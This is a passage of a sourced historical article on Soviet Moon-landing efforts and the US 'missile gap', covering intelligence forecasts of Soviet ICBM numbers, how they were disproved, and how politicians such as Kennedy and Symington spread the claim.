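The Soviet Union had several more successes with the R-7. In April 1961 the rocket carried Yuri Gagarin, the first person in space, in a capsule more than three times as heavy as the American Mercury capsule. According to The Black Vault's *National Intelligence Estimate*, a page on a 1973 estimate, US intelligence agencies later judged that the early Soviet programme had relied entirely on missile boosters and favoured flights that made headlines, were likely to succeed and cost little. Each success looked like more evidence of a broad lead, although most used the same rocket.

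That rocket was much too small to land people on the Moon, so the two countries started almost level in that effort. This was one reason President Kennedy chose the Moon as a goal in May 1961. The United States overtook the Soviet Union in lifting power in January 1964, a little over six years after Sputnik, when a Saturn I rocket put about 17 tonnes into orbit, counting its empty upper stage.

The Space Review's *Peeking behind the iron curtain* describes how whether Moscow was also aiming for the Moon became a major question for American intelligence agencies. In April 1961 the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could land people there in about 1969 at the earliest. They had no evidence of a landing programme because, according to The Space Review, there wasn't one yet. In April 1963 they still gave better than even odds that Moscow would try to land before the Americans or in close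 competition with them, according to The Black Vault's *Soviet Intentions Concerning Manned Lunar Landing*.

Outside the government, many people doubted that the Soviet Union was racing to the Moon. After visiting Soviet observatories in the summer of 1963, the British astronomer Bernard Lovell reported that the Soviets had given up on a landing for the time being. That October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said his country had no present plans to send cosmonauts to the Moon. Critics of the cost of Apollo, the American landing programme, asked why the United States was racing against itself. When NASA's head, James Webb, later warned Congress of a giant Soviet rocket, sceptics called it "Webb's giant" and suspected him of protecting his budget.

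In August 1964 the Soviet leadership secretly approved a Moon landing, aiming to beat the Americans. A year later Webb asked the CIA for its view. Sherman Kent, whose office drafted the estimates, replied that the Soviet Union probably meant to land people on the Moon at some time but was not competitive with Apollo, according to The Space Review. He was right about Moscow's chances, though wrong if he meant that it was not trying to compete. Soviet engineers had started three years late, with too little money and rival design bureaus working against one another. Astronautix's *The Soviet Space Program*, which compares one of the estimates with what Russians later disclosed, judges that by 1967 they were quite up to date on the Soviet schedule but weaker on the hardware.

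The rocket was real. The N1 stood over 100 metres tall and had thirty engines in its first stage, which its builders never fired together on the ground before flight. American satellites photographed it on the pad. All four launches failed:

- On 21 February 1969 a fire led the control system to shut down the engines after about a minute.
- On 3 July 1969, less than three weeks before Apollo 11 landed, the rocket fell back and destroyed its launch pad.
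- On 27 June 1971 it rolled out of control and broke up within a minute.
- On 23 November 1972 it flew for about 107 seconds before it exploded, shortly before the first stage had finished its work.

The Soviet Union cancelled its Moon-landing programme in 1974 and kept denying that it had ever existed. The denial convinced even close observers such as the broadcaster Walter Cronkite, who told American viewers on the fifth anniversary of Apollo 11 that the Russians had never been in the race. In November 1989, a group of American engineers visiting the Moscow Aviation Institute came upon the Soviet lunar lander, which students were using as a teaching aid.

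## Why did American intelligence expect hundreds of Soviet missiles in 1961?

The rocket that carried Sputnik and Gagarin was also the only intercontinental missile the Soviet Union had ready for use in 1960. American analysts, who called it the SS-6, expected Moscow to deploy hundreds, but in mid-1961 the Soviet Union had only four launchers for it.

The table compares the main projections with the true numbers, which CIA analysts worked out during the 1960s. The true numbers come from Parkinson and Potter's *Closing the Missile Gap*, an internal CIA history. In 1957 and 1958 the agencies projected numbers of missiles, not launchers, so the table converts those figures at the rate the agencies assumed in 1957, two missiles per launcher.

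| Estimate | Date | Projected for | Launchers projected | Actual launchers (mid-year) | Projected ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNIE 11-10-57 | December 1957 | between mid-1960 and mid-1962 | 250 (500 missiles) | 4 to 38 | 7 to 60 |
| NIE 11-5-58 | 1958 | 1960 | 50 (100 missiles) | 4 | 12 |
| | | 1961 or 1962 | 250 (500 missiles) | 4 to 38 | 7 to 60 |
| NIE 11-8-59 | February 1960 | mid-1960 | 35 | 4 | 9 |
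| | | mid-1961 | 140–200 | 4 | 35 to 50 |
| | | mid-1962 | 250–350 | 38 | 7 to 9 |
| | | mid-1963 | 350–450 | 91 | 4 to 5 |
| NIE 11-8-60 | August 1960 | mid-1963 | A: 400; B: 700; C: 200 | 91 | A: 4; B: 8; C: 2 |
| NIE 11-8-61 | June 1961 | mid-1961 | 50–100 | 4 | 12 to 25 |
| | | mid-1963 | 150–300 | 91 | 2 to 3 |
| NIE 11-8/1-61 | September 1961 | September 1961 | 10–25 | about 4 | 2.5 to 6 |

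The four Soviet launchers stood at Plesetsk in northern Russia, the missile's only operational base. Some counts add two pads at the Tyuratam test range in Kazakhstan, from which crews could have fired in an emergency. With six launchers instead of four, the February 1960 projection for mid-1961 would be 23 to 33 times too high.

The forecasts of Soviet missile numbers were least accurate for 1961 and improved for later years, although forecasts usually get worse the further ahead they look. The agencies correctly predicted a Soviet build-up, but they expected it more than two years too early and with the wrong missile.

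### Where the figure of 500 came from

In December 1957, two months after Sputnik, the agencies issued a special estimate, CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957). They judged that the Soviet missile programme had "an extremely high priority" and might already be on a "crash" basis. They expected trained Soviet crews to have ten prototype missiles between mid-1958 and mid-1959. They thought the crews could have 100 missiles one year later, and 500 two or at most three years after the first ten. Their evidence from the new test range was four launches, two of which had put the Sputniks into orbit. The Joint Staff's intelligence chief thought the other two had mainly tested satellite launchers and that flight tests of an actual ICBM had not begun.

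The agencies acknowledged that they had chosen the figure of 500 missiles arbitrarily. They used it to estimate whether the Soviet economy could support a programme of that size. Factories would need 10 to 14 months to reach a peak of about 40 missiles a month, and launch and guidance crews would number about 28,000 men. Basing the missiles on 50 trains, ten to a train, would cost about $2.5 billion. Basing them at 50 fixed sites would cost between $2.2 billion and $3.5 billion, depending on how much blast the sites had to withstand. The agencies concluded that Moscow could afford any of these versions, but said they had no evidence that it was planning one.

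The first conclusion was that the Soviet Union "will seek to acquire a substantial ICBM capability as rapidly as possible", and a footnote defined a substantial capability as 500 missiles. A reader who put the two together could easily mistake a planning figure for a forecast of what Moscow wanted.

The journalist Fred Kaplan gives a less innocent explanation for the number in a chapter reprinted in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird's CIA volume on the missile gap. He writes that when the bomber forecasts collapsed, Air Force intelligence essentially crossed out "bombers", wrote in "ICBMs" and kept the 500. The agencies had indeed projected 500 Bisons for mid-1960 only eleven months earlier, but 500 is also a round number that anyone might choose for an economic exercise. Kaplan adds that American targeting studies had put Soviet needs at about 500 bombers, so both figures may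 reflect the same idea of what Moscow wanted to destroy.

The next estimate, in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, moved the expected date of the first ten missiles to 1959. The agencies now thought that the Soviet Union could have 100 some time in 1960 and 500 in 1961, or 1962 at the latest. They repeated in a footnote that they had chosen these numbers to measure Soviet capacity, not to estimate probable stockpiles. The 1957 and 1958 figures were therefore estimates of capability, but politicians and journalists quoted them as predictions.

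### Working out what Moscow would need

In February 1960 the agencies first tried to estimate how many launchers the Soviet Union would probably have. They had no direct evidence of its deployment plans, so they asked how many missiles Soviet planners would want if they hoped to destroy American bombers and missiles on the ground.

That number depends on how many targets there are, how often a missile works, and how close it lands. Analysts express accuracy as the radius of the circle in which half the warheads would fall. Nobody knew the Soviet missile's accuracy or reliability exactly, so the estimators calculated the number twice, according to the CIA's full text. The "best" missile consistent with the evidence had a radius of 3 nautical miles at the start of 1960 and worked in flight 75 per cent of the time, while the "worst" had a radius of 5 miles and worked 55 per cent of the time.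 They allowed for some improvement by 1961.

To be very sure of severely damaging the American bomber bases, command centres and missile sites without blast protection, Moscow would need 225 of the best missiles on launchers, or 470 of the worst. Hitting the protected sites as well would take 480 of the best or 1,340 of the worst. The answers differed by a factor of six before anyone had considered what the Soviet leaders intended. By August 1960 the agencies had conceded, in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, that such results were "too various to provide a reliable basis" for estimating Soviet goals.

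The agencies also concluded from these calculations that 1961 was Moscow's best opportunity to gain an advantage, and they supposed that Soviet planners could see this too. Before 1961 the Soviet Union could not have enough missiles to threaten the American force. After 1961 the United States would have protected missile sites and more missile submarines, and the number of missiles needed to attack them would rise steeply. The agencies therefore based their forecast of the Soviet timetable largely on when American forces would be vulnerable. Howard Stoertz, who reviewed the episode for the CIA in 1968, describes this reasoning in a paper held in CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970).

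The estimators then checked the goal against what factories could make. According to Parkinson and Potter, the low end of the range, 140 launchers by mid-1961, matched the output of one missile plant, and the high end, 200, matched the output of two. The estimators assumed launchers for about three-quarters of the missiles because they expected that share to be in working order at any time.

Army and Navy intelligence preferred the low end of the range, and the State Department, the Joint Staff and the Air Force preferred the high end. The Air Force's estimates for later years were much higher than the others'. Its intelligence chief, Major General James Walsh, thought Moscow wanted a superiority so complete that it could dictate terms, not just a force that could deter or blunt an attack. He projected 640 launchers by mid-1963, seven times the true number. Neither Walsh nor the officials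 who disagreed with him could point to launch sites to support their estimates.

### The wrong missile

All these projections assumed that the Soviet Union would deploy the SS-6 widely. Parkinson and Potter call this assumption the major flaw of the February 1960 estimate, and say that analysts based it on their strongest evidence. Soviet crews kept testing the missile, and Allen Dulles told senators in January 1960 that 15 of its 21 successful long-range flights had taken place in the previous year. Analysts saw no sign of a second type of ICBM, so it was natural to suppose that the Soviet Union kept testing the SS-6 because it meant to deploy it.

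Soviet tests of the SS-6 did not show that the army planned to deploy it, because the rocket was also the Soviet space launcher and engineers had reason to keep improving it whatever the army decided. It was an awkward weapon that weighed about 500,000 pounds and could not be kept ready to fire for long, because its super-cold propellant could stay in the missile only briefly. Each launch site also needed an enormous amount of supporting equipment. Stoertz writes that the CIA later concluded that the Soviets had decided in 1958 to wait for a better missile.

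In 1958, American analysts wrote that a missile able to carry a 2,000-pound warhead over intercontinental range would be seriously difficult to supply and operate, and that one built for a 5,000-pound warhead would be worse. Recent evidence hinted that the Soviet warhead was the heavier one, but the analysts treated these difficulties as an argument against that evidence and estimated that it probably weighed 2,000 pounds. By 1960 they had correctly accepted a weight of 6,000 pounds. They could then have asked whether Moscow would want hundreds of such cumbersome missiles. Instead, they suggested that the missile might travel by rail and launch from little more than a concrete slab beside a special length of track, which would make the sites difficult to find.

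### The evidence against a large force

The slow pace of Soviet testing was the earliest warning that the estimate might be too high. According to Kaplan, CIA scientists had detected only six ICBM tests by the summer of 1958 and noticed that testing had stopped for some time. The agency kept its estimate because it could not tell how long to wait before concluding that the programme had slowed. In August 1959 Dulles convened a panel of missile engineers and officers led by Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft. The panel had met the previous November, when the total stood at ten tests, and had expected 20 to 30 more by July. Only 15 had followed.

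The panel dropped the idea of a crash programme and called the Soviet pace "deliberate", but it still thought Moscow could have 400 to 500 missiles in service by late 1962. The panel took the missing tests as evidence of how fast the Soviet Union was working, but hardly at all as evidence of how many missiles it wanted. In the short term, the panel expected ten missiles and guessed they would be at Polyarnyy Ural in the far north, a site that Soviet builders abandoned that same year.

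Soviet statements encouraged higher estimates. In February 1959 Khrushchev announced that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs. Two CIA missile specialists, Edward Proctor and Roland Inlow, accepted this as fact in a paper that June. In August 1960 the agencies still thought that series production had probably begun in early 1959, though they admitted having no direct evidence of the production rate. Army intelligence objected that there was no sign of missiles beyond those needed for tests.

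Analysts also looked for launch sites. The Air Force had a long list of suspected ones and had not shared the supporting data with the other agencies. After a hostile Senate hearing in January 1960, Dulles ordered a joint review, and a working group went through about 95 places. By April it had confirmed one, the test range at Tyuratam. It rated none as probable, four as possible and twelve as undetermined, and found the rest doubtful or ruled them out. One of the four possible sites was Plesetsk, the real base. A former member of the successor group writes in NSA's *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960* that the finding contradicted the official estimate that 35 missiles would be on launchers by mid-1960.

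The estimators replied that U-2 aircraft had photographed only part of the country, and that the Soviet Union was very good at hiding things. In Stoertz's summary, they believed that a lack of firm evidence of deployment was not evidence that there was none. This argument has some merit. Bird and Bird, both former CIA analysts of Soviet affairs, argue that the agencies had to prove a negative, which only photographs of every possible site could have done.

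The failure to find sites was evidence even if it was not proof, and its strength can be roughly calculated. In 1957 the agencies had assumed five launchers to a site, so 140 launchers would mean 28 sites. They had also estimated that a lightly protected site would take 9 to 15 months to build, so work on many of the sites for mid-1961 should have been under way by the summer of 1960. If the photographs covered only a tenth of the places where sites might be, and each site had an independent one-in-ten chance of appearing in them, the chance of missing all 28 would be about 5 per cent. Cloud, or the difficulty of recognising a half-built site, would raise that chance, and a rail-based missile would raise it further, but the failure to find any sites should still have lowered the estimates considerably.

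Analysts saw no sign of the construction that a large Soviet missile programme would need, and Parkinson and Potter write that nobody could explain this away. Contractors building American missile bases told Proctor and Inlow what the work involved, and Inlow estimated that a Soviet programme of 500 missiles on the projected schedule would need many factories and hundreds of thousands of construction workers, perhaps as many as 500,000. The Air Force still maintained that the other agencies were missing the evidence of a large programme, and the CIA barely changed its estimate. In February the agencies had projected 350 to 450 launchers for mid-1963, and in August Dulles chose 400.

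### Three programmes and thirty-six footnotes

By August 1960 the agencies could no longer agree on a range, so they drew up three illustrative Soviet programmes, and each agency said which it thought closest to the truth. Dulles chose programme A, with 400 launchers by mid-1963, and the Air Force chose B, with 700. Army and Navy intelligence chose C, with 200, while the State Department, the Joint Staff and the representative of the defence secretary's office put the likely programme between A and B. The estimate had 36 dissenting footnotes. In the main text the agencies admitted that they could not positively identify any operational launch site beyond the test range, or any troops training to use ICBMs.

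In one footnote, the Army's intelligence chief argued that much of the direct evidence consisted of "negative indications", and that rejecting it as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation". He applied this reasoning to his own figures. In February 1960 the Army and Navy expected about 140 launchers in mid-1961. In August, according to Bird and Bird, they expected about 50, and by June 1961 they expected "a few". Over the same period the Air Force's estimate went from 185 to about 200, and then to at least 120. All the agencies by then shared the same evidence, so the Army's cuts show that a reasonable analyst could have lowered the estimate sharply by the summer of 1960, a year before the satellites settled the question.

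The services competed for money, so the Army had reason to prefer a low estimate of Soviet missiles and the Air Force a high one. But the Army's footnote gave an argument that anyone could test.

In February 1961 Sherman Kent dictated a note to prepare Dulles for briefings to Congress and others. In the note, which remained an unpublished draft, he wrote that the evidence on Soviet missile production and deployment was so fragmentary that he would have preferred to make no numerical estimates. But because the ICBM was the one threat that the United States could not answer, he felt that the estimators "do not have the option whether or not to talk in numbers".

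### How the question was settled

A U-2 flight on 1 May 1960 might have given American analysts their answer. Francis Gary Powers set out to photograph Tyuratam and the suspected missile complexes at Plesetsk and Yur'ya, among other targets. Parkinson and Potter believe his pictures would have identified the launch sites at both complexes and revealed that the Soviet Union was building a second type of ICBM. Soviet air defences shot him down near Sverdlovsk, and Eisenhower sent no more U-2s over the Soviet Union. He had earlier halted the flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, partly because Moscow protested. In October 1960 Proctor, who by then led a CIA task force of about 30 analysts on the problem, reported that he could not yet foresee a major breakthrough.

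The CIA's first spy satellites, in a programme code-named CORONA, had failed repeatedly since 1959. The fourteenth in the series went up on 18 August 1960 with a camera and 20 pounds of film, and returned the film in a capsule. Its pictures covered more Soviet territory than all 24 U-2 flights together, but they were much less sharp, and this first batch contained no direct evidence about missile bases. A mission launched on 10 December photographed Plesetsk.

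The second break came from an accident on 24 October 1960, when a new Soviet missile exploded on its pad at Tyuratam. The explosion killed or injured hundreds of people, including Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the Soviet missile forces. Moscow Radio announced that he had died in an air crash. American analysts noticed that an unusual number of aircraft had flown to Tyuratam from Moscow and from Dnepropetrovsk, where the missile was made, and that the range then went quiet for three months. Agents later reported an explosion. Test launches in February and March 1961 confirmed that the Soviet Union had a second ICBM, which the Americans named the SS-7, and a launch in April revealed a third, the SS-8. The SS-7 was smaller than the SS-6, used storable fuel, and needed far less ground equipment. These advantages gave analysts good reason to think that Moscow might have passed over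 the SS-6.

Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, approached the CIA and the British in August 1960 and first met his Western handlers in April 1961. A report of 16 May records his view that the missile gap was a hoax. He said Khrushchev wanted people to think that the Soviet Union had a tremendous ICBM programme when it had practically none, but warned that it would eventually have many missiles. Parkinson and Potter judge that his word alone could not have settled the matter, and it did not change minds at once. In briefing notes also written in May, the CIA could not rule out as many as 450 Soviet launchers by mid-1963.

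The main text of the June 1961 estimate (CIA, 1961) put the current Soviet force at 50 to 100 launchers, about half the earlier projection. For the first time, the agencies formally acknowledged that they might have found so few launch sites because few existed. They could not yet choose between this and the older explanation, that coverage was poor and Soviet security was good. An annex contained separate arguments by the State Department, the Army and Navy jointly, and the Air Force. The Air Force predicted 1,450 launchers by mid-1966.

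Satellite missions in June and July showed two new ICBM complexes and made clear that many suspected sites were either not missile sites or were in the early stages of construction. Hyland's panel, with mostly new members, met again in early September and concluded that the Soviet Union might have as many as 50 launch pads in use or under construction, but no more than 25 ready for use. On 21 September the agencies adopted a range of 10 to 25 and expected little growth in the next few months. Stoertz acknowledged that even this range was somewhat high.

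In the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), the agencies attributed the change to recent evidence, including what they had learned about the new missiles from that year's activity at the test range. The Air Force's intelligence chief again dissented. He thought the Soviet Union's urgent testing, and the experience it was gaining, would lead it to deploy launchers faster over the next year or two than his colleagues expected.

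## Who spread the missile gap, and did they know it was false?

Estimates of Soviet missiles were secret, so most Americans learned of the missile gap from newspapers, Senate hearings and campaign speeches. Some of the people who spread the claim had seen only leaked Air Force figures, while others had heard the CIA's figures from Allen Dulles.

### The Gaither Report

In 1957 Eisenhower asked a committee of outside experts how to get earlier warning of a Soviet attack and how to protect civilians from one. The committee, named after its first chairman, Rowan Gaither, also considered whether American bombers could survive a surprise attack. Its report of 7 November 1957 warned of an approaching time of danger. Fred Kaplan, in the JFK Library's panel discussion *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, summarised the fear that Soviet missiles might destroy so much of the American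 force that the country could no longer retaliate in strength. Kaplan writes elsewhere that the committee could not have known how little evidence lay behind the intelligence forecasts.

Eisenhower went on television the same day. According to Time, he conceded that the Soviet Union was "quite likely ahead in some missile and special areas" but maintained that the West was stronger overall.

The report stayed secret, but Chalmers Roberts of the *Washington Post* learned what was in it. The University of Oregon's *Soviet Progress vs. American Enterprise* quotes the headline of his front-page story that December, "SECRET REPORT SEES U.S. IN GRAVE PERIL". Senator Symington pressed for publication, but Eisenhower refused, so the public knew the report mainly through Roberts's summary. Three years later Kennedy (1960), in *Excerpts of Speech by Senator John F. Kennedy, American Legion Convention*,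 used a phrase from Roberts's article when he cited the committee as portraying a "nation moving in frightening course to the status of a second-class power".

### Leaks and missing tests

The Air Force leaked its estimates to journalists. The best known was Joseph Alsop, a syndicated columnist whose brother Stewart had warned of the bomber gap. The historian Timothy Naftali told the JFK Library panel that Alsop and others led the debate in the press, using the leaked estimates that made the wildest assumptions about Soviet missiles.

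One of Symington's informants was Thomas Lanphier, his former assistant at the Air Force, who now worked for Convair, which made the Atlas missile. Lanphier had heard that the Soviet Union was testing far more ICBMs than the CIA reported. In the summer of 1958 the two men took this to Dulles, who said that the Soviet Union had launched six. Dulles asked an interagency committee to check the higher figures, and it found nothing to support them. According to Kaplan, one reasonable explanation was that Lanphier's sources had counted shorter-range missiles, which the American radar in Turkey could also detect.

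Symington was not convinced, and on 29 August he gave the president a top-secret letter. *Letter From Senator Symington to Eisenhower* cites one source that put Soviet long-range tests at about 80 and another at about 55. Symington also noticed an inconsistency in the CIA's figures. Six Soviet tests seemed too few for a programme that would soon produce 500 missiles, when the United States planned about 100 test flights by the time it had some 64 Atlases in service.

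Symington concluded that the figure of six tests was too low, but in fact the forecast of 500 missiles was too high. Dulles's staff gradually accepted this over the following months. Symington seems to have believed what he wrote, since he argued it in a letter that no voter would see. But he also wanted to be president, and Lanphier's employer stood to sell more missiles if the Soviet programme was large.

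Civilian strategists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force, stopped receiving National Intelligence Estimates after 1958 and relied on Air Force figures. In "The Delicate Balance of Terror," published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1959, RAND analyst Albert Wohlstetter argued that counting missiles mattered less than asking how much of the American force would survive a first strike. This was a better question, but the answer still depended on how many missiles the Soviet Union had. Kaplan writes that RAND analysts thought they were being cautious when they tested their conclusions against an attack by 150 or 250 missiles. They did not know that some intelligence agencies expected only about 50.

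### Kennedy's "years of the gap"

John F. Kennedy, then a senator from Massachusetts, made the missile gap part of a general attack on Eisenhower's defence policy. Kennedy (1958), in *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August 14, 1958*, predicted that the United States would lose its nuclear superiority and compared this to England's loss in 1558 of Calais, its last foothold in France. He borrowed the terms "gap" and "missile-lag period" from James Gavin, a general who had run the Army's research, and said that the most critical years "would appear to be 1960-1964".

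Kennedy offered what he called a somewhat oversimplified formula for deterrence. Deterrence would hold as long as the sum of Soviet striking power, Soviet defences and the vulnerability of American forces was no greater than the sum of American retaliatory power, American defences and Soviet vulnerability. He gave no values or units for the six terms, so nobody could calculate the result, but he said it would in all likelihood be "weighted very heavily against us" in those years.

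In August 1958, Kennedy expected the Soviet Union to have "several times as many" missiles as the United States. This was milder than the official figures, which allowed for 500 Soviet ICBMs in 1961 against 65 planned Atlases. He thought Moscow would probably use its advantage for intimidation and small wars, through which "the periphery of the free world will slowly be nibbled away". He blamed the administration for fitting its military strategy to its budget, and said the country could still afford to close the gap.

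Early in 1960 Kennedy made an argument that did not depend on the exact number of Soviet missiles. In *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy at Luncheon Meeting, Mauston, Wisconsin* (1960), he admitted that people who wanted a larger defence budget might be wasting money, but said that their opponents were gambling with the nation's survival. On another occasion he said he wanted to avoid "conflicting claims and confusions over dates and numbers", but by October he was using numbers himself.

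### Khrushchev's bluff

Khrushchev's boasts supported these warnings. In February 1959, he claimed that the Soviet Union was mass-producing ICBMs, the same week that Lyndon Johnson opened Senate hearings on American defences. Time's *What About the Missile Gap?* reports that Khrushchev also claimed pinpoint accuracy "to any part of the globe". Eisenhower replied that American progress was remarkable and that the country should not adopt a "hangdog attitude of humiliation".

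The Soviet Union did not put an ICBM on combat duty until January 1960, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. Khrushchev nevertheless said his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". His son Sergei later wrote that when he asked his father why he said such things, Khrushchev answered that the number of missiles was not so important, and that "the important thing was that Americans believed in our power".

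Naftali, who has studied the Soviet leadership's records, says Khrushchev feared the United States would exploit Soviet weakness if it saw the extent of it. In late 1959, after visiting the United States, Khrushchev decided his country was spending too much on its armed forces. He chose to cut conventional forces and invest in missiles that would take years to develop, and he needed to hide the weakness in the meantime. John Prados, another historian on the panel, added that the Soviet Union had recruited William Whalen, an American officer on the Joint Staff with access to the National Intelligence Estimates. Khrushchev may therefore have known what the Americans believed about his missiles as well as how many he had.

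### The changed yardstick

Eisenhower suspected the claims were wrong. When charges of a missile gap began in 1958, he had his staff secretary, Andrew Goodpaster, find out what had become of the bomber gap. Goodpaster reported that the bomber forecasts had relied on assumptions that proved false, such as a second Bison factory. When Symington brought his letter, Eisenhower told him that Symington's Air Force sources could not know everything that more senior officials knew. Eisenhower did not mention the U-2 or the radar in Turkey.

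As with the bomber gap, Eisenhower could not explain his confidence without revealing the U-2 flights, so critics who had heard the Air Force's figures concluded that he was either misinformed or misleading them.

Secrecy was only part of Eisenhower's difficulty. The loss of Powers's plane in May 1960 made the U-2 public, but its photographs covered too little of the Soviet Union to settle whether a missile gap existed. Publishing the official estimate would not have helped him either, because the agencies were forecasting more Soviet ICBMs than the United States planned to have.

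In January 1960 the administration changed the kind of figures it gave Congress. Thomas Gates, the new defense secretary, told a House committee, "Heretofore we have been giving you intelligence figures that dealt with theoretical Soviet capability." The new estimate instead described what the Soviet Union would probably do. Gates told another House committee that there was no missile gap, partly because the agencies had changed their assumptions.

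The new method was sounder, because the old one had compared the largest force the Soviet Union could build with the force the United States actually planned. But the change made the threat look smaller just when the administration needed it to, at the start of an election year in which Johnson, Symington and Kennedy all wanted the Democratic nomination for president.

On 29 January Johnson opened a joint Senate hearing on the question. He reminded his colleagues that Gates's predecessor, Neil McElroy, had testified a year earlier that the Soviet Union "could have a 3-to-1 missile superiority in the near future". He said he wanted to know "why the yardstick for measuring this threat was changed". According to Parkinson and Potter, Dulles repeatedly replied that the agencies had relied not only on a new yardstick but also on fresh evidence, which gave them a better understanding of Soviet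 decisions. The committee's lawyer cross-examined him until after half past five, and most of the senators remained sceptical.

Prados tells a story in which Symington asked Dulles to divide 36, the forecast number of Soviet missiles, by 12, the number of American Atlases. The *New York Times* then reported that the head of the CIA had conceded a three-to-one Soviet lead. Prados says that Dulles had refused to discuss the estimate, but Parkinson and Potter, who cite the transcript, describe him presenting its projections on a chart. The story may belong to a different hearing, or may have been embellished when it was retold.

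Other officials made Gates's denial harder to believe. On 13 January, nine days before it, Herbert York, the Pentagon's head of research, had agreed before a House committee that the United States was behind, though "in terms of numbers of missiles only; not in terms of development", according to a paper in the CIA's files. Gates and York could both be right, because the United States still had far more bombers, but to newspaper readers it looked as if one official had admitted the gap and another had denied it.

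### What did Kennedy know?

Dwayne Day shows in *Of myths and missiles* that the government briefed Kennedy on Soviet missiles before he became president, contrary to the common defence that it kept him in the dark until then. Dulles briefed Kennedy at home on 23 July 1960, after the Democrats had nominated him, and Johnson, his running mate, five days later. Each briefing lasted a little over two hours and covered Soviet missiles and bombers, among many other subjects. Dulles reported to Eisenhower that Kennedy had asked how the United States stood in the missile race. Dulles had told Kennedy that this was a question for the Defense Department, and Kennedy had said he hoped to see Gates.

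Day suggests checking whether Kennedy toned down his speeches after the briefing, and Kennedy did not do so in any obvious way. A month later Kennedy (1960), in *Speech of Senator John F. Kennedy, VFW Convention, Detroit, MI*, told veterans that "the missile lag looms larger and larger ahead". His 18 October text for the American Legion said that the country was entering a period when the Soviet Union would be "outproducing us two or three to one in the field of missiles". On television that month he said that the Soviet Union would be "ahead of us in those very decisive weapons of war" in the early 1960s.

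These were all predictions, and in August he had also called the United States "still the strongest power in the world today". His ratio of two or three to one also agreed with the official figures. The table compares the February 1960 estimate with the American plans that Symington listed in 1958.

| Year | Soviet launchers forecast (mid-year) | American ICBMs planned | Soviet advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
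| 1960 | 35 | 24 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 1961 | 140–200 | 65 | 2 or 3 to 1 |
| 1962 | 250–350 | 120–130 | 2 or 3 to 1 |

The American plans may have grown between 1958 and 1960, and the table leaves out some Titan and submarine-launched Polaris missiles planned for 1961. Even so, Kennedy did not need the Air Force's higher figures to reach his ratio. Day writes that CIA analysts thought there were no more than a dozen Soviet ICBMs. That is about how many they believed were ready to fire in 1960, but Dulles was forecasting 400 launchers by mid-1963. Howard Stoertz noted in the CIA's 1968 review that the forecast for mid-1961 was "substantially unchanged" on election day. If Dulles gave Kennedy the official view in July, he confirmed that a gap was coming.

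The case that Kennedy misled voters rests on his failure to tell them that the missile figures were in dispute. The Arms Control Association cites a study by Daniel Horner, who found that Kennedy chose the Air Force's numbers over those he had heard from administration officials in open and closed hearings. Although Kennedy knew of the dispute from the hearings, he told the American Legion that "every objective expert" agreed the country was slipping, and dismissed reassurances as the claims of people who wanted to stay in power. He also implied that a new administration could soon reverse the trend, although the Soviet Union would go on building missiles whoever was president.

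Nobody in Washington knew in 1960 that the missile gap was false, though people in Moscow did. Kennedy could not have known. He relied on a forecast that the CIA also believed, but he presented it with a certainty that nobody, including the CIA, could justify.

### The retreat

On 6 February 1961, less than three weeks after Kennedy took office, his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters at a background briefing that there was no missile gap. He had expected them not to attribute the remark to him, but newspapers reported it the next day. Kennedy's press secretary denied the reports, and on 8 February Kennedy said that it was too early to judge whether there was a gap.

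The denial suited a president who had campaigned on the gap, but the official estimate did not yet support McNamara. Eight days after the briefing, Sherman Kent dictated his note on the fragmentary evidence. Kaplan told the JFK Library panel that by about March the officials in charge understood fairly well that there was no gap, or that any gap favoured the United States. If so, they reached that view well before the agencies, which in June still estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers.

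Alsop reversed himself in September, four days after the agencies adopted the range of 10 to 25 launchers. He told readers of the *Washington Post* that the maximum estimate had fallen from about 200 to "well under 50". He explained that the old figure would have been just enough for Moscow to consider a surprise attack and that the new one was not. His figure of 200 matched the top of the secret forecast for mid-1961, which suggests that he had good sources for the official estimates as well as the Air Force's.

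The administration publicly abandoned the claim the next month, during a crisis over Berlin in which Khrushchev was acting as though he had the stronger position. On 21 October Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, told a business audience in Virginia that the United States was ahead. He said the American forces that survived a Soviet surprise attack would be at least as powerful as the forces the Soviet Union could use in that attack.

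Naftali finds it odd that nobody in the administration suggested telling Khrushchev this in private, since the Kennedy brothers had a secret channel to him. The speech instead exposed his bluff to the world. Naftali believes Khrushchev responded by pressuring the United States wherever he could in 1962, and that this led to the Cuban missile crisis, though he grants that Khrushchev had other reasons too.

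Kennedy later joked about his part in spreading the missile gap. In a conversation he secretly recorded as president, McNamara blamed the "myth" on "emotionally guided but nonetheless patriotic individuals in the Pentagon". Kennedy said he was one of those who had spread it, "a patriotic and misguided man", and the room laughed. He also suggested that Eisenhower's officials had helped to spread it. In the spring of 1963 he asked McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, for a history of the episode.

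## Did American estimates of Soviet weapons always err on the high side?

The bomber gap and the missile gap were overestimates, but American intelligence began the Cold War with an underestimate. In July 1949 the CIA put the earliest possible date for a Soviet atomic bomb at mid-1950 and the most probable date at mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. Within days an American weather aircraft collected radioactive debris over the North Pacific, yet the CIA repeated the old dates in a memorandum of 20 September. President Truman announced the Soviet test three days later. The analysts had not known how much Soviet physicists had learned from spies in the American bomb project. The Soviet bomb was a close copy of the American plutonium bomb.

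The agencies then overestimated the Soviet stockpile. In a memorandum of August 1950, the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union had 25 atomic bombs, but Garthoff writes that it had no stockpile of ready weapons that year. In April 1950 the agencies had predicted that the Soviet Union would have 200 bombs by mid-1954, and by November they had raised the figure to 245. NSC 68, the policy paper that set out American strategy for the Cold War, used the figure of 200 to identify 1954 as a year of great danger.

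### The missiles of the late 1960s

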